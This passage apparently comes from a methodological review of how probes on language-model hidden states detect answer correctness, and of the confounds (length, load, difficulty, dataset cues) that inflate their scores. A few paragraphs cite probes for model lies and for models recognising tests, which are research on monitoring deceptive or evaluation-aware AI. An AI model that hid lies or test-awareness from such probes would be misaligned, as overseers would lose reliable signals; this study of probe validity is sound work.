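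Length can be closely tied to signs of error. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in a GSM8K answer, the estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable positions elsewhere it fell by 0.7. "Wait" often signals a possible mistake, so a probe trained to detect errors could easily learn the same jump. The experiment covers only 55 occurrences and does not show whether the estimate rose because more work was expected or only in response to the word itself.

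Probes can also read what fraction of its answer a model has completed. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) divides reasoning traces into progress buckets and trains linear probes to predict the right one. The best probe was correct 35.9% of the time, but only 21.2% on traces longer than 16,000 tokens.

All this limits what controlling for prompt length can achieve. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses linear regression to remove the part of each number in the hidden state that prompt length predicts. The hidden state can still encode the anticipated length of the answer after this step. In the GSM8K experiment, length features of the prompt accounted for less than two-fifths of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) takes a more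 direct approach and regresses the length of the reasoning out of both the hidden states and the difficulty labels before training a difficulty probe. This still leaves any nonlinear effect of length.

### The same problem, presented badly

To study load, researchers have to change a prompt without changing the problem in it. Gupta and colleagues did this with CogLoadBench, which contains five-step chains ("Lutu becomes Nogu", and so on), maths word problems, and analogies in which the model has to infer a rule for rewriting short codes. Each prompt contains K problems of one kind, one target and the rest distractors, and repeats the target question at the end.

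Each base problem had low-load and high-load versions with the same target question and answer. Five presentation factors were varied one at a time, with 200 base problems for each factor and problem type. The table gives the AUROC for telling high-load from low-load prompts, averaged over five models.

| Factor | High-load version | Prompt length | Hidden-state probe | Load score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
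| Distractor quantity | More distractors in the prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Distractor similarity | Distractors that resemble the target but need different reasoning | 0.488 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| Task interference | A side task, such as working out 34 × 26 | 0.787 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Discontinuity | Steps from different problems shuffled together | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Underspecification | Part of the target replaced by something to infer, such as "the latter" | 0.487 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

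The hidden-state probe is a plain logistic regression on the hidden states at the question's final token, taken from all layers and compressed to 30 numbers. Gupta and colleagues tested it on base problems not used in training. Prompt length identifies distractor quantity perfectly, since more distractors mean more text, but it is no better than chance for three of the other factors. The probe also perfectly separates shuffled prompts from ordered ones, which contain the same statements, so a probe can detect load even when prompt length does not differ.

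A probe could score 1.000 without detecting any strain on the model, because prompts with a side task include a request for an extra field in the answer, and the probe could be detecting that request instead. The distinction matters little for a truth probe, since either signal can serve as a proxy for correctness if accuracy differs between prompts with and without the side task.

How much harm a factor can do therefore depends on both how readable it is and how much it affects accuracy. Shuffling can do a lot of harm because the probe detects it perfectly and it lowered the models' accuracy on analogies by 31 percentage points, nearly as much as on maths. Side tasks are just as easy to detect but lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points. Underspecification cut accuracy on the chains from 91.3% to 54.4%, although the probe could barely detect it.

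The 0.641 figure probably underestimates the information in the hidden states. The compression keeps the directions in which the states vary most and can discard subtle ones, and a single probe had to cover a different kind of rewording in each type of problem.

### Telling load from difficulty

The last column of the table is the Extraneous Load Score, or ELS. Gupta and colleagues compute 30 summary features from the model's activations as it processes the prompt. These features measure how strong and how widely spread the activations are, how much they change between layers, and how closely the context's representation matches the question's. A small neural network then combines the features into a score. Because the training pairs differ only in presentation, the network cannot learn to separate them by the difficulty of the underlying problem.

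Another test of the load score changed only the difficulty of the problems. In the maths problems, "gives away 63 stickers" became "gives away 7 boxes of 9 stickers each". In the analogies, the harder version replaced a visible pattern with a shift along the alphabet. Average accuracy fell by 16.9 points on maths and by 56.6 on analogies. As a share of the average gap between low-load and high-load prompts, the load score rose by 6.1% on maths and fell by 6.2% on analogies, so it did not consistently rise with difficulty.

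The results behind the maths average range from −4.4% for Qwen3-14B to +16.7% for Qwen3-4B. The factors that are easiest to detect probably account for much of the average gap, so a shift of 6% of that gap could be a larger fraction of the gap for a subtle factor such as underspecification.

More importantly, this check concerns the load score, not the plain hidden-state probe. It shows that a measure of load can be fairly insensitive to difficulty. But a truth probe takes the full hidden state as input, which can encode both load and difficulty, and nothing in its training stops it from using both.

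Load is also not a single quantity. When Gupta and colleagues trained the score on four factors and tested it on the fifth, the average AUROC was 0.650. It was 0.989 for distractor quantity, 0.754 for discontinuity, and between 0.458 and 0.579 for the other three. Adding four matched pairs from the held-out factor raised the average to 0.850, and 16 pairs raised it to 0.897. Most of the first increase came from side tasks, which rose from 0.458 to 0.971, while underspecification reached only 0.539 with four pairs.

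The features evidently contain the information, but what the network learns about one factor often does not apply to another. Controlling for distractors therefore does not control for load in general. The network transferred better between kinds of problem. When Gupta and colleagues trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, the AUROC was between 0.708 and 0.805.

### The number of instances

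The effect of example count has been measured through distractor quantity, which varies the number of instances K in the prompt. As K went from 1 to 50, average accuracy on maths fell from 89.3% to 75.3%. On analogies it fell from 75.5% to 38.3% by K = 20, probably because each distractor shows the model another rule it might apply. On the chains, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 96.2% at K = 5, then fell to 78.6% at K = 50. A probe that reads K could therefore predict many errors across a wide range of K, but get the direction of the change in accuracy wrong within a narrow range.

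The effect also appears in real documents. Gupta and colleagues asked four models questions about legal contracts, first with only the relevant passage and then with 49 random passages from other contracts added. The average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 74.4 to 47.5.

In all these prompts, more instances also meant more tokens, so the perfect AUROC for distractor quantity cannot show whether the probe detects the number of instances or the length of the prompt. Separating the two would require prompts of equal length with different numbers of instances, such as one with a few wordy problems and another with many short ones.

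The instances in CogLoadBench are distractors that the model should ignore, but many prompts contain worked examples that it should follow. Worked examples also change the hidden states. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on prompts with one number of examples did worse on prompts with a different number.

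## Control tasks with random labels

Hidden states encode difficulty, length and load, so a truth probe can score well by relying on these confounds. It can also score well because a flexible classifier with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, even a meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this second effect by training the same probe on random labels, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their method detects probes that memorise but not probes that rely on difficulty, though a later variant could be adapted to detect those too.

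### A random tag for every word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads the hidden state over a word and assigns one of 45 tags, such as "adjective". The control task works like this:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
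4. Test it on new sentences and compute selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and remembering its tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would help on new sentences, and every probe would score at chance.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. They compared a linear probe with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, then shrank the probes to 10 dimensions.

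| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The full-sized probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the network probes do almost as well on random labels, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises many of the random labels. Shrinking the probes made them more selective and barely reduced their accuracy on the real task, whereas dropout, the usual way to regularise a network, did not reliably improve selectivity.

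Measuring selectivity can still reveal errors in current work. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), neural-network probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models. Control probes did as well or better in every case. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well just by learning which labels were common.

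### Difficulty passes the test

A truth probe that detects only difficulty will have high selectivity, because it will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which have no connection with difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check and takes a high value to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion for truth probes.

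The simpler check of shuffling the correctness labels across all questions also fails to separate difficulty from correctness. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) ran this check on probes for medical questions. AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled training labels. The paper concludes that the probe is "reading the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states". But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including difficulty, so a probe that read only difficulty would also have fallen to about chance. The probe that Bulut reconstructed, which scored 0.849 across problems but fell to chance within them, would almost certainly have passed this check.

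A plain shuffle of the labels tests the procedure. If shuffled labels give an AUROC well above 0.5, then probably either test data has leaked into training or the researchers have picked the best of many layers without correcting for that selection.

### Random labels are not equally hard in every model

Selectivity assumes that accuracy on the control task reflects only the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and with random weights. The paper used two ordinary probes and its own method, which learns a prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

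| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random-weight GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Neural-network probe | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 48.75 | 35.76 |

The two columns would match if the control task measured only the probe, but they differ, and the gap for prompting is very large. Prompting looks worst by selectivity on the trained model (19.80, against 24.43 and 40.81 for the other two). Yet it learned by far the least from the random-weight model, where it reached 13.14% on the real tags, barely above the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

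GPT-2 represents which word it is processing, and each word determines its random tag, so a probe can predict the tags even though GPT-2 never learned them. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the hidden states make words easy to identify, not that the probe is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang had used a similar idea to compare layers. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity was harder to read from the second layer.

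This weakness is useful for truth probes because a probe can learn random labels through whatever they are tied to. Tying the labels to a confound therefore measures how accurate a probe can be using that confound alone.

### From words to positions

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with position. They had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and saved the hidden state at each token of the reasoning. Then they gave each model the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with a saved one. A saved state counted as a success if the model answered correctly. This label differs from whether the original reasoning reached the correct answer, since a state from a failed chain of reasoning can still produce the right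 answer in the new prompt.

Linear probes predicted the label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes and defined selectivity as the real probe's AUROC minus the control's.

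The origin control adapts Hewitt and Liang's design by assigning a random label to each position instead of each word, so all states at the same position share a label. Probes trained on these labels averaged about 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, giving selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. A probe that could decode the exact position would score close to 1, so the linear probes evidently recovered position only roughly.

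The within-position control randomly shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so every position keeps its exact success rate. The control probes scored 0.55 and 0.53, and selectivity averaged 0.284 and 0.263. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement, where the real probe was near chance. Position therefore explains little of the original scores.

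Question difficulty could explain more of the selectivity. The shuffle moves labels between questions, so it destroys any tendency for the model to succeed on some questions at every position. A probe that detects which questions are easy would do well before the shuffle and worse after it, which also produces positive selectivity. The within-position figures rule out position as the main explanation, but not difficulty.

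*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control that swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a balanced-brackets task, the control probes stayed within about 0.001 of 0.242, the accuracy achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000.

### Difficulty bins and length bins

Mehrafarin and Konstas's construction should also work with difficulty or length in place of position, though they did not test this. For difficulty, researchers would estimate each question's pass rate from attempts not used for the probe and sort the questions into bins by pass rate. They would then shuffle the correctness labels within each bin, separately in the training and test data, train a control probe on the shuffled training data, and subtract its AUROC from the real probe's.

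Suppose there are two equally large bins, with 80% of answers right in the easy one and 20% in the hard one. A probe that reads only the bin ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties in another 32%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Shuffling the labels across all answers gives a control AUROC of 0.50, so the probe's selectivity is 0.30. If the labels are shuffled only within bins, each bin keeps its share of right answers, so the control AUROC stays at 0.80 and selectivity is zero.

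Shuffling labels exposed a confound in an eye-tracking study. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) describes a classifier that uses how widely programmers' gaze spread over code to predict whether they answered a comprehension question correctly. Its AUROC was 0.72, and it still averaged 0.71 when Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the correctness labels within each of the two programs. The classifier was telling the programs apart. Most wrong answers had come after one program, whose code had a different shape on the screen. The paper reports no detectable signal among readers of the same program.

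Shuffling labels within bins controls only for the variables used to define the bins. If questions in one bin still vary in difficulty, a probe can gain selectivity from that variation. Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer labels to shuffle in each bin, and shuffling has no effect in a bin where every answer is right.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), which studies models that screen content, already uses length bins in a similar control. It keeps the probe's direction fixed instead of retraining, and shuffles the test labels 200 times among prompts of similar character length to measure how high the AUROC gets by chance. The shuffled data keep the link between length and label, so a probe that only tracks length scores about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The paper uses ten length bins, repeats the test with five and twenty, and marks a result as unstable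 if the conclusion changes. Keeping the direction fixed takes less compute than retraining, but it tests only whether this one direction predicts the labels beyond length.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes how evidence bears on causal claims, shuffles labels by group. All items from one scenario get the same random relabelling, so "favours" might become "challenges" throughout. Items within a scenario that shared a label still share one, but the labels no longer mean the same thing from one scenario to the next. A probe that beats this null must have found something that the scenarios have in common, which could still be a confound.

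### Random directions and untrained probes

Researchers can also keep the original labels and replace the probe with a random direction, to test whether the probe does better than an arbitrary direction on the same data. They usually give the random directions the same norm as the probe's direction. The norm matters in steering but does not affect AUROC, because rescaling the scores does not change their ranking.

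The spread of scores from random directions is more informative than their average. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, so the average over many random directions is always close to 0.5. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies containing an altered year into separate claims, and sometimes restored the true year. At the last layer, a probe trained on other data reached an AUROC of 0.98 in separating 108 claims with the restored year from 62 that copied the altered one, while 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

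After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, only the last layer's probe beat random directions, and that advantage disappeared when the random directions matched the spread of the claims' own hidden states. At two other layers, the probe beat probes trained on shuffled labels but not random directions. This suggests that the real training labels mattered at those layers, but many arbitrary directions would have separated these particular claims about as well.

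The spread can also be narrow. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions scored close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, on a test with 100 texts of each kind. Because the spread varies, researchers have to measure it on their own data.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compares directions built from role-play by honest and deceptive characters with random directions. It tests them on lies in which a model denies knowing something it knows, using only replies with the same wording, such as 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." At the middle layer, results for the three main role-play directions fell within the central 95% of results for 1,000 random directions on Llama and Qwen, and only reached the edge of that range on Gemma. On Mistral, one exceeded it.

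Contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe without labels, needs this baseline for another reason. The method does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so the evaluation flips every prediction if accuracy falls below 50%. No probe can then score below 50%, and random probes average above it. On some easy datasets, probes with random, untrained weights averaged about 75%. Trained probes still scored higher, but the relevant baseline for them was about 75% rather than 50%.

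Choosing the best layer inflates scores in a similar way. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions meant to show whether a model recognises a test. The usual statistic for these directions is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, which can't be negative. Directions built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

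Unlike random labels, a random projection does not give a chance baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces each hidden state with 64 random mixtures of its numbers and trains a new probe on them. The mixtures keep much of the original information, so the paper treats this as a test of how much survives compression.

Randomising the model's weights tests whether a probe's signal comes from the model's training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) did this to Llama-3.1-8B and trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the signal depended on something the model had learned. But training also teaches a model to represent negation, familiar names and difficulty, and a probe that reads any of these could pass the same test.

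## Baselines that see only the question or the answer text

Controls that use random labels or untrained weights cannot show whether a probe is detecting difficulty rather than correctness, so researchers also build baselines that have no access to the hidden states. A question-only baseline predicts correctness from the question alone, and an answer-text baseline predicts it from the words of the answer. A probe has to score higher than these baselines.

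### Predicting success before the answer begins

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their class-mean probe, which reads the hidden state at the end of the question, with three baselines on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the baselines, which the paper calls assessors, use an embedding of the question's text, a list of 3,072 numbers from a separate OpenAI model. One assessor fits a logistic regression to the embedding, and the other fits boosted decision trees, which can learn non-linear patterns. The third baseline is the confidence each model states when asked for a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models, with the probe and both assessors trained only on trivia.

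| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.50–0.67 |
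| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the boosted trees beat the probe for every model, by 3 to 11 points. The probe's trivia score alone is therefore no evidence that the hidden states hold more information than the question's text. The comparison slightly favors the text, though, because a class-mean probe is a much cruder classifier than boosted trees.

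The argument that the signal is not specific to one dataset depends on the probe's transfer to the other datasets. The probe beat the best rival for each model by 7 to 22 points on cities and by 6 to 12 on people. (These margins are calculated from the scores for each model. The paper's text gives 5 to 18 and 10 to 22.) Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also report that about 160 training questions were enough for a robust probe, and that questions a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest of all. Among the correct answers about people, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest for one model.

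These results are still consistent with a probe that detects familiarity. The paper also reports that probes trained on the smaller datasets mostly point in unrelated directions, which suggests that some of them capture cues specific to their dataset.

The probe reads the model's hidden state before the model attempts an answer, so it is also a question-only predictor. When it beats the assessors, this shows that the questions this model finds difficult are easier to identify from its hidden state than from a general-purpose embedding.

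How large such a win looks depends on the baseline. In the arithmetic row, the assessors were trained on trivia and then had to judge questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so their failure is unsurprising. A digit count fitted to arithmetic questions would have been a stronger baseline. The largest model's stated confidence reached 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used weaker text baselines but trained them on the same kinds of question as the probe. One baseline counts the words in the question, and the other uses which words appear in it. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths, the probe reached 0.84, the word-based baseline 0.64 and the word count 0.61. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, the word count scored higher than the linear probe (0.73 against 0.68) when the model made a single attempt.

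On programming tasks, the word-based baseline came closer to the probes. It scored 0.86 and 0.84 for two coding models whose probes scored 0.91 and 0.90. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it scored 0.83, higher than the probe's 0.81. Much of a programming task's difficulty can evidently be predicted from its wording.

The maths figures are also too noisy to be reliable to two decimal places. Each is an average over three benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning effort solved 28 of them (93.3%), so a third of its average depends on how two failures are ranked against 28 successes. For this model, the probe's score fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, and the word-based baseline's fell from 0.68 to 0.58, but two failures are too few to say much about the gap between the probe and the baseline.

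Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to the model rather than a quirk of the dataset, because their probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did. They also used the probes to choose among models and settings, a task for which a good estimate of difficulty would be enough. The resulting system matched the best option's 92% accuracy on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

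### Where question-only baselines get their scores

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked for dataset features that let a predictor do well from the question alone. Their baseline is a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to store many facts. A classifier on top of it predicts whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly, and reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

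A baseline that sees only the question can use several shortcuts to predict whether a model will answer correctly. The model may be good at science and poor at history, so the topic predicts the result. The format does too, because a question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some questions also have several right answers when the answer key lists only one. The model's other right answers are then marked wrong, and the baseline can learn which kinds of question have this defect.

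On ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, the encoder scored 0.826 and a hidden-state probe 0.888. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that training and test questions came from different domains, the encoder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. The probe's lead therefore grew from 6 points to 13. On a dataset that requires longer explanations, the same split cut the lead from 15 points to 7.

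The paper overstates what the probe's lead over the baseline shows by treating it as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Some of the lead may come from ordinary information about the question, such as how obscure a name is, which a larger text model could detect but a tiny encoder can't. Leads over different baselines are also hard to compare, because a probe has less room to improve on a baseline at 0.826 than on one at 0.576.

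### Adding the first 512 tokens of the answer

Once a model starts to write, its hidden states could hold information about that particular attempt. Bulut tested whether signals from early in the attempt improve on a question-only baseline, and fixed the features, classifier and success criterion before looking at the test data. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each made one long attempt per problem on 89 MATH problems. The test set contained 17 of those problems, with 33 usable attempts.

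The baseline was a logistic regression on facts available before the first token of the answer:

- the benchmark's human difficulty level and the topic;
- five counts from the problem's text, such as its characters and its numbers;
- which of the two models was answering.

The second predictor had the same inputs plus fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens of the answer. These covered the model's uncertainty about each next token, how much its predictions changed from one token to the next, and how far its final-layer hidden state moved. Bulut would count the test as a success if the 95% interval for the gain in AUROC excluded zero.

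AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test failed its criterion. The second outcome was whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens. For that outcome, the early signals lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, with an interval for the change from −0.213 to +0.033. Later analyses with windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens showed no detectable gain either.

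The early signals may still be informative, because the interval does not exclude a gain of 0.167, which would have taken the AUROC almost to 1. Bulut calls the result an absence of detected gain and notes that the plan set no threshold below which a gain would count as negligible.

The test had only 33 attempts, which is too few to settle much. Removing the human difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, which is hard to explain except as noise. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so the early signals could not improve on it. For Ministral's 17 attempts, the early signals raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. The test also used summaries of the hidden states, and a probe trained on the full vectors might find information that the summaries leave out.

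### A score from the other attempts

Bulut's other, much larger analysis uses neither the hidden states nor the question text. It scores each answer by the pass rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers to 91,573 maths problems, this score reached an AUROC of 0.873 (interval 0.870 to 0.876).

For 92% of the problems there was just one other attempt, so the score was simply 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a score with only these two values,

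AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

where a is the share of right answers whose partner is also right, and b is the share of wrong answers whose partner is right. If every problem had exactly two attempts, an AUROC of 0.873 would mean that a − b is about 0.75. In other words, the second attempt would be right 75 percentage points more often when the first was right. Most of these problems are ones that the model either reliably solves or reliably fails.

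More attempts per question give a better estimate of its difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B answered 64 graduate-level science questions from GPQA 256 times each, and predicting whether an answer was correct from the pass rate of the other attempts at the same question scored 0.917. Lucky guesses would tend to lower this figure, since each GPQA question has four options. On 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each, the same baseline scored 0.981, while the published probe that Bulut reconstructed scored 0.849 on the same answers.

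The pass rate is useful for judging how much of a probe's score difficulty could explain on a given dataset, and on these datasets it could explain a great deal. These figures do not show that any published probe reads difficulty, since a probe could reach 0.87 in another way. The pass rate is also not a practical alternative to a probe, because computing it requires extra attempts and an answer key.

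### Answers that look wrong

A finished answer is itself a source of information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

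They marked the answers in two ways. The first automatically counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference conclusion. In the second, two other language models judged each answer, and they agreed 99–100% of the time. With keyword labels, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.870 in a transfer test, and the probes reached 0.856. With judged labels and a model of 4 billion parameters, the features reached 0.947 and the probes 0.818 under strict marking. Under lenient marking, the features reached 0.970 and the probes 0.837.

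Combining the features with the hidden states added nothing, because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. A reader could therefore often see that an answer was wrong without understanding the logic.

Villuri and colleagues ran a similar comparison before the model began its answer. Four measures of task difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, outperformed every probe on the hidden states at that point.

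The hidden states may still contain a signal of correctness. They must also encode a good deal about the answer's length and completeness, and a probe might combine these signals. But because the text explains the result equally well, the experiment can't separate correctness from length and completeness. Villuri and colleagues therefore moved to a task in which the model only judges a given conclusion, with one word.

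### How keyword labels create a signal

Switching from keyword labels to judged ones cut the share of answers labeled strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. By the judges' standard, at least 65% of the answers that the keyword rule accepted were therefore wrong, and more if the rule missed any correct answers.

If the reference conclusion is "The pump is off and the valve is open", the answer "The valve is off and the pump is open" contains every keyword but is wrong. "The pump has stopped and nothing blocks the valve" is arguably right but shares fewer of the words. An answer that restates all the premises will also contain most of the keywords, whatever it concludes.

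The keyword label partly measures how much the model wrote and how many of the prompt's terms it repeated. Hidden states encode such things, as the experiments on length show. A probe trained on these labels can therefore learn to detect length and repetition, and it will score high even if the model doesn't represent correctness at all, because the test labels contain the same error.

Testing on new problems does not remove the artefact, because long, repetitive answers contain more keywords on those problems too. A text baseline helps detect it, since the baseline will also score well if the labels depend on the text. A high score doesn't show whether the labels are faulty or wrong answers really do look wrong, so researchers still have to check a sample of the labels by hand or with independent judges.

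### Six cues in TruthfulQA

The same problem affects datasets in which people wrote the answers. TruthfulQA is a standard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and many probing studies use it. Its current two-choice version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tried to tell the two apart without the question. They used six cues:

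- whether the answer opens with a negation;
- how many negations it contains;
- how often it hedges;
- how many words it has;
- how long its words are;
- how varied its vocabulary is.

A logistic regression on these cues classified 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation cues, the AUROC fell to 0.592. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and in no false ones, because the true answer to a question like "What happens if you break a mirror?" is that nothing happens. A classifier can use this negation to identify true answers without any information about mirrors.

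Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether classifiers trained on hidden states pick up the cues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs that reverse the cues, so that the false answer is longer and contains negation and hedging, while the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier trained on Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states for TruthfulQA chose the true answer in 26.7% of these reversed pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained it instead on 476 TruthfulQA pairs selected to make the cues nearly useless, it reached 45.0%. On 131 ordinary pairs, it scored 63.4% with the original training and 61.1% with the selected pairs. Five of the nine classifiers they tried improved significantly on the reversed pairs when trained on the selected pairs.

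These results bear on *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports probes with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA for 11 models. The paper concludes that the probes do not rely on surface form, because length alone scored 0.54 and a probe still reached 0.926 on unseen paraphrases of the answers. Neither check controls for negation, the strongest of the six cues, and a paraphrase of "No, nothing happens" will usually still contain a negation.

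The six cues reach only 0.715, too low to account for the higher scores, such as 0.97, but they come much closer to explaining the 0.80 of GPT-2, the smallest model. The 0.97 belongs to Llama-3.2-3B, the same model whose classifier did so badly on the reversed pairs. Cho and colleagues read the last token in a middle layer, whereas Namjoo and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the final layer, so the poor result does not refute the good one. The reversed pairs are still an obvious next test for the probe that scored 0.97.

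Text cues alone come even closer to matching a probe on HaluEval, a dataset of true and invented answers. In its question-answering part, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so almost any classifier that can measure length would appear to detect truth very well. The six cues reach an AUROC of 0.973, and a probe that Cho and colleagues trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

### What makes a baseline fair

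A few simple text features take little compute and are easy to interpret, but beating them proves little. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' maths experiments, word counts usually did much worse than the probe. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia experiments, boosted trees trained on a good embedding beat the probe. The two studies used different questions and probes, but the contrast suggests that whether a probe outperforms a text baseline can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. The baseline should at least have the same training examples and labels as the probe, and be fitted with comparable care.

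A language model fine-tuned on the text is a much stronger baseline. For questions, that strength is mostly an advantage. A text model that has learned that a certain politician is obscure is still using only the question, so a probe that is supposed to read the attempt at an answer should have to beat it. The comparison is stricter than necessary when the claim is only that a model represents which questions are hard for it, because many of the same questions will be hard for two models trained on similar text.

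When a baseline sees the answers, the same strength makes its score hard to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA's answer choices alone and reached 83%. The model had been pretrained on much of the internet, so it may have recognised which answers were true, which is what a truth probe should do. A probe that fails to beat it could therefore still be detecting truth. The six cues avoid this problem because they contain no facts about the world.

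Answer-only baselines can also miss a shortcut. Suppose that in half of a dataset's questions the true answer begins with "No" and the false one with "Yes", that the reverse holds in the other half, and that the wording of each question shows which half it belongs to. Neither the question nor the first word of the answer then predicts the label alone, but together they always determine it, and a hidden state at the end of the answer can encode both. Namjoo and colleagues therefore warn that a low score for their cues does not mean that a dataset is clean.

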